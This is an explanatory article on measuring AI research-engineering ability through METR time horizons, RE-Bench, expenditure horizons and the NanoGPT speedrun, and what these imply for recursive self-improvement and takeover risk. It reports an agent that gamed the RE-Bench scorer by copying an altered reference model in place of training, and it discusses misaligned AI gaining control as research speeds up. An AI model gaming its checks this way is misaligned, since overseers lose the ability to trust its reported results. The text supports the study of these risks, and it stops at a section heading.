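# Time horizons on AI research engineering tasks as a gauge of recursive self-improvement and takeover risk

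## The route from automated AI research to takeover

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Researchers, companies and forecasters use time horizons to judge how soon AI systems could do AI research. If they could, each generation of systems might help to build a better one, and progress might become too fast for humans to supervise. Some writers on AI risk expect this to end in takeover, in which AI systems with aims their developers did not intend gain control that humans cannot reverse.

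The best-known time horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, investors study METR's chart of these horizons for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading, and AI companies compete over their scores. Philanthropies provide most of METR's funding, though the companies give it free computing credits for testing their models.

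### The work of an AI laboratory

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Much of this is programming. Designing an experiment can mean writing and debugging code or assembling a dataset, and running a large one can mean spreading it over many machines and watching for failures. Research engineering is this practical side of the work, which includes writing training code, running and debugging experiments, and making models faster or better. A typical task is optimising a kernel, the code that maps an operation such as matrix multiplication onto a chip. A faster kernel lets a laboratory do more training on the same hardware.

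The rest is research judgement, often called taste, which is skill at choosing which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the stages of a career to show that there is no sharp line between the two. A new employee gets a broken button to fix. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. At each stage, the employee starts with less of the task spelled out. Automatic tests of AI mostly use well-specified tasks, whose goal is stated in full and whose result a program can check, so they cover junior work far better than senior work.

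The systems that take such tests are agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, so they can read files, execute code, check the results and try again over many steps.

### Why people count in human hours

Ordinary benchmarks become less useful as AI systems improve. Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports that the best score on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports in open-source software, was about 2% in late 2023, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached 93.9%. At that level, scores hardly distinguish a strong system from a stronger one. The harder test that replaces the benchmark uses a different scale, so nobody can draw a long trend line through both.

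METR's remedy was to time human experts on the tasks and use that time as the measure of difficulty. This puts one-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale, along with models released years apart. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the method for lay readers. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives time horizons of four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, though the later figure has a very wide margin of error.

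METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects two common misreadings. A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run by itself; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. And a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

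Research projects are often like that, which is why length is thought to matter. But Clark points out that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person only a few hours each. An agent with a modest horizon could therefore do much of a researcher's daily work if someone else divided it into tasks and combined the results. How much of a laboratory's work can be divided this way is an open question, and the horizon required for full automation depends heavily on the answer.

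### From assistance to self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and called the result an intelligence explosion. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later versions of the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky required what he called "seed AI" to get better at improving itself, not just at its tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design, may rewrite any part of its own code once it can prove that the change is beneficial.

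Current versions of recursive self-improvement do not require a single program that edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through a whole research organisation, including its agents, human staff, automated evaluators and computers. The loop is recursive if improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making the next ones. A rising share of AI labour does not establish this by itself, since agents might do more of the work without making later work easier.

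Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with building the next ones. Full recursive self-improvement needs no human work. Companies define the term differently. Anthropic uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote, "We are not there yet." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, and by that definition it is already under way.

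The automation of AI research can be divided into three stages. At first, AI assists researchers, who hand over parts of each piece of work but remain responsible for the whole. Later, people choose the questions and judge the results, while AI agents do nearly everything in between. In the last stage, AI builds its successor alone.

By late 2026 the leading laboratories were somewhere between assistance and directed work, and further along in engineering than in research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, but still had large gaps in its judgement about goals. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road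 to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's usage data, researchers rarely gave agents high-level planning. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 2026 report found that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Human researchers remained in control, and much of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant.

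So a laboratory's research can speed up a good deal while people still run it. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. By the time the horizon is long enough for AI to work alone, much of the acceleration may already have happened.

### Five premises

The argument from long horizons to takeover has five steps:

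1. The measured horizons reflect ability at research engineering.
2. That ability carries over to the real work of a laboratory.
3. At some horizon, AI can do most or all of that work.
4. This speeds up AI progress, and the gains feed back into further research.
5. The speed gives misaligned AI the means or the opportunity to take over.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's findings at Anthropic as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He thinks such a fast transition would probably kill everyone, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that the laboratories could stop. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, also describes automated coding leading to runaway progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes weaker claims. He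 gives at least a 60% chance that AI research and development with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028, and treats misalignment as a danger to prepare for.

METR designed its task suite to capture skills needed for research or software engineering (METR, 2026), and the suite includes RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering problems. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. If he is right, the hours on METR's chart may not correspond to any definite amount of research skill, even if the models really are improving.

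Premise 2 can fail even if the measurement is sound. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that its human times resemble those of a new hire who knows little about the project. An experienced employee would often be faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam tries to quantify the gap between benchmarks and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research tasks. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of roughly 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while benchmark extrapolations give lengths more than 30 times as long. His comparison depends on adjustments for ambiguous or impossible requests, and his benchmark figures are estimates derived from a capabilities index, but errors in those steps would have to be very large to close the gap.

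Whether AI can do all of the work (premise 3) depends mostly on research judgement. Clark thinks that the field advances mainly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so even fairly uncreative systems could advance themselves, though more slowly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a Princeton-led team including Peter Kirgis, tested agents on open-ended research. The team gave them the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for model use and computing. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed promising directions but dropped them based on poor or synthetic data, and they never fundamentally changed course after the first day. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. But the failures seem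 to reflect poor judgement rather than an inability to keep working for long periods, so a longer time horizon on well-specified tasks might do little to fix them.

Premise 4 requires distinguishing faster AI progress from progress that keeps accelerating by itself. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better AI is better at research, but each further improvement is harder to find because people pick the easy ones first. It concludes that the feedback from better AI could plausibly outweigh this growing difficulty, even with a fixed stock of chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) conclude from rough calculations that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although they appear to be strengthening. Naam, in *Can AI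 self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

METR's finding at Anthropic fits either view, since a laboratory can double its pace once and then stay at the new rate. The finding also bears on premise 4 independently of the first three premises, because METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. That evidence would hold even if every published time horizon were misleading.

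Premise 5 links faster progress to takeover risk in two ways. Faster progress brings more capable systems sooner, which could supply the means for a takeover. It also shortens the time for checking them. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* observes that each round of the loop leaves less time to verify a new model before it helps build the next. Faults might also accumulate. Clark calculates that if an alignment technique (a method for making AI systems behave as intended) is 99.9% accurate in each generation, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations (0.999^50) and about 61% after 500. This calculation assumes that faults carry forward and that nobody repairs any of them, so it is more an illustration of the worry than a prediction.

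Automation could also make oversight easier. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that researchers freed from routine coding could use the time for oversight. But companies might just as easily use that time to build the next model.

None of the first four premises concerns what an AI system is trying to do. A long horizon is evidence about capability. An agent that finishes forty-hour tasks half the time will have the same horizon whether it shares its developers' intentions or has aims of its own, unless it fails on purpose. Premise 5 therefore needs separate evidence that some of the systems are misaligned. Chan and colleagues want companies to track several measures, including the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process, which they list separately from tests of the systems' capabilities.

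## Human experts and AI agents given the same budget

Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, but those people never compete with the agents on equal terms. A more direct test gives an expert and an agent the same problem, tools and budget, and compares their results. An agent that does much worse than an expert with equal resources probably can't replace that expert. Matching the expert is weaker evidence that the agent could replace them, since an agent could do as well on a tidy problem and still fail at the job the problem was based on.

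### RE-Bench

METR released the best-known test of this kind, RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), in November 2024. The models tested are long out of date, but later comparisons build on its method. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes seven environments and reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts.

An environment is a self-contained research engineering problem. The participant, human or AI, gets a starting solution to improve, a machine with one to six H100s (Nvidia chips for training AI models), and a way to score new solutions. Depending on the environment, the goal is to make code faster, lower a model's loss (a measure of its prediction error), or raise the success rate on a set of problems.

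Neev Parikh, who co-wrote the paper, explained the design in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in December 2024. The team wanted participants to make some progress quickly, because all-zero scores would be uninformative. It also wanted enough room for improvement that even a strong expert would not run out of things to try within eight hours, and it avoided problems whose solutions were widely available online.

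Raw scores in seconds and raw scores in prediction error can't be averaged, so the team put them on a common scale. The starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution, which the team prepared in advance, gets 1:

normalised score = (raw score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

If the starting solution has 20 points and the reference solution has 60, a solution with 50 points has a normalised score of 0.75, and one with 80 points has 1.5. The experts scored above zero in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

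In one environment, Optimize LLM Foundry, the participant starts with a script that fine-tunes a language model, that is, trains an existing model further on new data. The participant has to make the script run faster while still producing essentially the same model. An engineer would probably start by measuring how long each step takes, then remove unnecessary steps, use the chips more efficiently, and time the script again after each change. The scorer measures the running time and checks the finished model against a reference model.

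Parikh described an agent that skipped the training, slightly altered the reference model and copied it over as its own result. This met every stated criterion with a training time of zero. Nobody had prompted the agent to cheat, and METR had not been looking for deception. Any test of this type depends on its scorer, and an agent that tries many solutions has many chances to find the scorer's flaws.

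RE-Bench gives human experts and AI agents the same amount of time. Parikh said the team considered an equal money budget but chose time because it was simpler. With a money budget, people and agents would ideally be free to divide it differently between labour and computing, and it would have been hard to collect enough human attempts for every division. An hour of an agent's work cost much less than an hour of an expert's, so equal time meant unequal spending on labour.

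### Many short attempts or one long one

An agent can split an eight-hour budget into 16 independent half-hour attempts and submit the highest-scoring solution. This is called best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts.

Keeping the best of several short attempts helps a participant whose results vary a lot. If each half-hour attempt has a 10% chance of finding a very good solution, the chance that at least one of k attempts finds one is 1 − 0.9^k. That is 34% for the four attempts that fit into two hours and 81% for the 16 that fit into eight. Agents on RE-Bench behaved somewhat like this. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but they produced and tested new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts did, and a few were excellent. On the kernel problem, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that ran faster than any from the nine experts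 who tried it.

With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agent, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

The agents' fourfold lead after two hours was smaller than it sounds, because the ratio compares improvements over the starting solution, and the experts had made little improvement by then because they were still learning the problem. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, put the leading models between the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts over eight hours, before best-of-k raised the models' scores.

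The experts' 32-hour figure is also a best-of-k result, taken from the best of four experts who each worked separately for eight hours. If 24% of single attempts reach the reference solution, the best of four independent attempts will reach it about 67% of the time (1 − 0.76^4), at least when all environments are pooled. But four people who don't talk to each other repeat each other's mistakes, and people plan differently for a week than for a day, as METR (2026) points out in a later survey of ways to measure agents. One expert with 32 hours, or four experts working together, might have done better than the experiment suggests.

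Best-of-k also needs a reliable way to pick the best attempt. RE-Bench has one because a program scores every solution. A laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars to find out whether a new training method will help its largest model, so 16 cheap attempts would leave it with 16 candidates and no cheap way to choose among them. Wijk and colleagues list this among the reasons RE-Bench may overstate how much research agents can automate, since its environments are smaller than real projects and have clearer goals and faster feedback. But they also note that agents' output is so cheap compared with human labour that larger budgets and better set-ups might have raised their scores.

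### Why the curves cross

On a plot of score against budget, the agents' curve rises steeply and then flattens, while the human curve starts slowly and keeps rising. The budget at which the human curve overtakes the agents' is the crossover budget. For the agents of late 2024, RE-Bench put it between two and eight hours.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation. It compares an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but can reach only the low ones. The robot picks those quickly and cheaply, after which further hours yield almost nothing, while people are slower but can still reach the higher fruit. In the model, an agent can beat a person when each has $1,000 to spend, yet a second agent with another $1,000 doesn't double the gain, because it has the same reach as the first and the low apples are already gone.

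It also follows that an agent will look worse when tested on a problem that similar agents have already worked on, but not necessarily on one that humans have worked on.

The crossover budget and the time horizon are easy to confuse because both can be measured in hours. Researchers find a crossover budget by holding the problem fixed and varying how much time both sides get. For a time horizon, they give the agent an ample budget and try longer and longer problems until it fails half of them. A crossover budget of six hours means that a person with less time than that would get a worse result than the agent, possibly because neither achieves much in that time. It doesn't show that the agent can do six-hour tasks. In RE-Bench, the agents were ahead at two hours, yet Anthropic puts the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than both models tested there, at about an hour and a half.

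METR also uses RE-Bench to calculate its time horizons, but first turns each environment into a pass-or-fail task. The general procedure, as METR describes it in the survey, is to pick a score, look up how long people take to reach it, and count the agent as successful if it scores at least that high. This method ignores human scores at other time budgets, so an agent that barely beats the eight-hour human score gets the same pass as one that beats it tenfold.

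As agents improve, their time horizon keeps getting longer. The crossover budget also gets longer at first, but once the agents' curve no longer falls below the human one at any budget, there is no crossover budget to report.

### Beyond the human baseline

By early 2026 such pass marks had become too easy to reach. METR enlarged its task suite in January, but in its February progress report it described even the enlarged version as nearly saturated, meaning the strongest models passed almost everything in it (METR, 2026). The AI Futures Project had already used the saturation of RE-Bench as a milestone in its forecasts. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench as another example, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

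Tests with a continuous score stay useful for longer. Anthropic runs one for each model release. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up over the starting code. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

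Within a year, Claude went from slightly below the human mark to 13 times that mark. Anthropic concludes that Claude is now superhuman at optimising steps within a well-defined experiment. The models all started from the same code and faced the same checks, so comparing them supports a large improvement. Scoring them only on whether they reached 4x would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

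It is harder to estimate how much human work 52x corresponds to, because Anthropic gives only one point on the human curve. A 4x speed-up is two doublings, and 52x is about 5.7. If a researcher made every doubling as quickly as the first two, at two to four hours each, they would reach 52x after roughly 11 to 23 hours. Later doublings are usually harder, so the real figure is probably higher, and some researchers might never reach 52x. Without human attempts at longer budgets, the test can't show whether there is a crossover, or where.

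The multiple also depends on the starting code. Slow code leaves room for large gains, and Anthropic itself warns against reading 52x as a speed-up of real training. Specialists have already worked for years on a laboratory's main training code, so testing what an agent can add to it requires a problem on which people have already done most of the easy work.

### From hours to dollars

Time is also an odd budget for a laboratory, which has to decide whether to spend its next dollar on a researcher, an agent or more chips. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a related worry about time horizons. If the length of tasks that agents can complete triples each year and their cost triples too, they stay as competitive with people as before. If their cost grows faster than that, part of the trend reflects higher spending, and agents become less competitive even as their horizons lengthen.

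Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved. This is good evidence about tasks with a definite end. But research engineering also includes open-ended problems, such as making training faster, where one can always spend more and what matters is how much improvement each extra dollar brings.

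In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for such problems, the expenditure horizon. It is the largest budget at which an agent scores at least as high as a person with the same budget, counting spending on human labour, AI use and computing for experiments. The agent improves the result more than the person does below this budget, and less above it.

An agent at its expenditure horizon saves no money, since a person would have got the same result for the same price. The saving is largest at some smaller budget. If people need $2,500 to find an improvement and an agent finds it for $800, using the agent saves $1,700. Once the agent's next improvement would cost more than a person's, a laboratory saves money by switching back to people. METR regards this saving as closer to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon is, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

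### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers), about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. Contestants must reach a fixed loss on a fixed body of text using eight H100 GPUs, but they may change almost anything about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

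The contest is small, but METR (2026) traced its history and found that one early record introduced Muon, an optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts a model's parameters) that developers later used in much larger models such as Kimi K2. Early records mostly borrowed known techniques, while later ones more often contained new ideas, which people kept finding well into 2026. However, methods that work on a small model may fail on a large one, and training speed is only one part of AI research.

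To draw the human curve, METR had to estimate what the records had cost. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total. Those six records made training 9.8% faster, or about 1% for every 14 hours. METR also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind each record from the code and the discussion around it, which gave 10 hours per 1%. For the same six records, the model's estimates were well below the contributors' own, so METR multiplied the model's figures by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

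The rate hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, which surprised METR because the remaining improvements should get harder to find. The steady rate let METR draw the human curve as a straight line over the relevant range, with $2,500 buying a 1% improvement, $5,000 buying 2%, and so on.

METR then let six models work alone from record 78, which was 85.56 seconds. Each model had access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 on AI use and computing over five days. Training times vary by chance from run to run, so METR later reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave them expenditure horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons between about $600 and $3,300.

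Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon. It crossed the human line at $3,300, when it had made training 3,300 / 2,500 = 1.32% faster. Its final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting one, while a person with the full $10,000 would have gained 4%. GPT-5.5 crossed the human line at $2,300, with a gain of 0.92%, and finished at about 1%.

A cheaper agent would barely change the result, because Opus 4.8 ran out of improvements before it ran out of money. Experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents probably ran them inefficiently. But even if Opus 4.8 had found its whole 1.5% improvement at no cost, its expenditure horizon would have been only 1.5 × $2,500 = $3,750.

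### How far to trust the crossing

The price of the human work is the weakest number in the calculation. METR's figure leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor said he spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that the contributors reported for the six records. METR also left out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some records. It left out what the contributors spent on computing too, but this matters less because the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records.

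METR therefore repeated the calculation with a lower and a higher human price. The table gives its expenditure horizons and the gain at each crossing, found by dividing the horizon by the price.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at crossing | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
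| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold change in the human price changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. METR argues that the gain at the crossing should be steadier than the horizon, and this holds between the two higher prices. At $1,000, however, the gain falls sharply because people working that cheaply overtake the agent before it has made much progress, and the ranking of the two models reverses. A separate problem is that the $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 limit on a run. It seems safest to treat these horizons as a rough ranking of models, with the dollar amounts uncertain by a factor of several.

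Not all of the measured gains were useful either. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made and judged about 70% of the ideas fit to merge into the project. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. He called the work "mostly fiddling with knobs", meaning small changes to settings that would help little on other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely permutations of the same few settings. He rejected some changes as brittle, such as one that froze part of the model just before it reached the target loss. But he praised GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds text to the chips, which it devised after studying the logs from its training runs.

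On those shares, the useful part of Opus 4.8's gain was about 0.9%, which would have cost about $2,250 in human labour. That is a modest return on a run with a $10,000 budget, and very little compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates for the whole contest. METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in the speedrun. The test does not cover people using agents as assistants, who might do better than people or agents working alone.

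The starting point is also hard to choose. METR first tried record 12, from November 2024, and found that the models remembered later records from their training data. One wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". A recent starting point avoids this problem, but agents have already worked on the recent code. The official history credits AI agents, each working with a person, with four records between late 2025 and early 2026, all before record 78. One of those agents noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. If the apple-picking model is right, each such find leaves less for the next agent, so METR's runs may understate what the models could have done on code that only people had worked on.

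Despite these doubts, the results help to interpret Anthropic's 52x figure. Mythos Preview achieved a larger multiple in one test than the speedrun's contributors did in two years, but it started from code with plenty of room for improvement. Opus 4.8 found a 1.5% improvement in code that those contributors had already optimised. The models and the problems differ, so this is a loose comparison, but the state of the starting code probably accounts for much of the gap. Work on a leading laboratory's main training code is likely to resemble the speedrun more than Anthropic's test.

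### Newer models

METR's six models did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...*. The closest evidence on them comes from Prime Intellect, an AI company that also provides computing power. Prime Intellect uses a different version of the speedrun, in which contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. They may change only the optimiser, the training schedules, the model's initial state and some settings.

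In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on this problem on their own for two weeks. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200s, the H100's successor. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time, 2,990, by only 2%. The agents used far more computing than most speedrun contributors ever use.

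The lead didn't last. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 models, lists a human record of 2,600 steps and a baseline of 3,290. Fable 5 came closest to the record with 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap from the baseline. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. Of the models METR had tested, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. The ranking isn't entirely fair because some runs lasted much longer than others, and the newest models' training data may have included some of the human solutions.

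Fable 5's progress over time may matter more than its rank. Its best result within 24 hours was 3,010 steps, or 41% of the distance, and it doubled that gain in an 8.7-day run. Opus 4.8 also kept improving, from 16% of the distance within a day to 39% after three. The apple-picking model assumes that agents soon exhaust what they can reach, but these agents had not done so after several days. Prime Intellect did not estimate what the human records cost, so nobody can calculate an expenditure horizon from these runs. But a curve that keeps rising for a week would cross the human curve later than the agent curves METR measured, if at all.

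METR expects that agents will eventually beat people at every budget on some problems, at which point the expenditure horizon will have no finite value. METR suggests then comparing the costs of reaching a fixed score, which works even if the curves never meet. If a person needs $10,000 for a result and an agent needs $500, the agent is 20 times cheaper. If agents beat people at every budget across all of frontier AI research, that would meet many companies' definitions of automated AI research. A larger crossover budget on one problem is a step in that direction, but the NanoGPT speedrun has a fixed goal, and checking its results takes fairly little compute because it involves averaging many training runs of under two minutes each. Much of a laboratory's work has neither a fixed goal nor such an easy way to check results.

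## How a time horizon is calculated

METR calculates a time horizon from an agent's results on a suite of tasks. It fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to how long the tasks take humans, then finds the task length at which the curve gives a 50% or 80% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR has since enlarged the suite but kept the procedure almost the same.

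### Timing people

The original suite has 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. Another 97 tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics chip so that a tool for testing trading strategies runs about 30 times faster. The remaining seven tasks are the research engineering problems of RE-Bench.

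For HCAST and RE-Bench, people made 558 timed attempts, and 286 of them succeeded. METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one and four hours give a length of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would increase task lengths by about 25%. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but counting them would also increase task lengths. For RE-Bench, METR instead counts every task as eight hours long and sets the pass mark at the average score that people reached in about that time.

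METR uses expert estimates for tasks that lack usable human completion times. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), these estimates supply the lengths of 29% of the tasks in the current suite. The share is much higher among the longest tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Both the human completion times and the estimates of task length are noisy. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Because these errors are large, the tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR could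 not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

The choice of people to time can matter even more. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

### Fitting the curve

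The agent attempts each task six times (originally about eight), and each attempt either passes or fails. METR groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

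P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people a time t. The fitting procedure chooses two numbers for each model, the 50% horizon h and the slope b. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b), whether the doubling is from one minute to two or from ten hours to 20. (METR's own version uses natural logarithms, so its slopes are about 1.44 times as large for the same curve.)

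On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures determine the slope, b. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so b(log₂ 289 − log₂ 27) equals the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The difference between the base-2 logarithms is 3.42, so b is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

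The same slope gives predicted success rates for other task lengths. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so its rate is 1 / (1 + exp(0.41 × 0.73)), or about 43%. A 40-hour task is 3.05 doublings longer, which gives about 22%. Both percentages are calculated from the two horizons, and nobody has measured them. The second is also an extrapolation, since the suite contains no task longer than 30 hours.

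A model with a horizon of under five hours thus gets a predicted success rate above one in five on a task that takes a full working week. This is because the curve has a gentle slope. The slope is gentle partly because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. To measure the effect, METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline number, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the results were strictly better.

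The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so, as METR acknowledges, better results on very hard tasks can lower it. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks.

METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the results of Opus 4.6. The reasonable ones gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. The version that best predicted results on unseen families of tasks used one slope for all models.

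Task selection is a larger source of error. METR estimates its effect by recalculating the horizon many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's authors said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

### What a 50% success rate means

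A 50% success rate averages over tasks that an agent always passes, tasks it always fails, and tasks it passes some of the time, so it doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

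This limits how much a second attempt can raise the success rate. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 50% success rate would pass at least one of two attempts 75% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed third, the figure is about 58% (1/3 + 1/3 × 0.75). Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's attempts at a task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent.

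### How much of the suite is AI research

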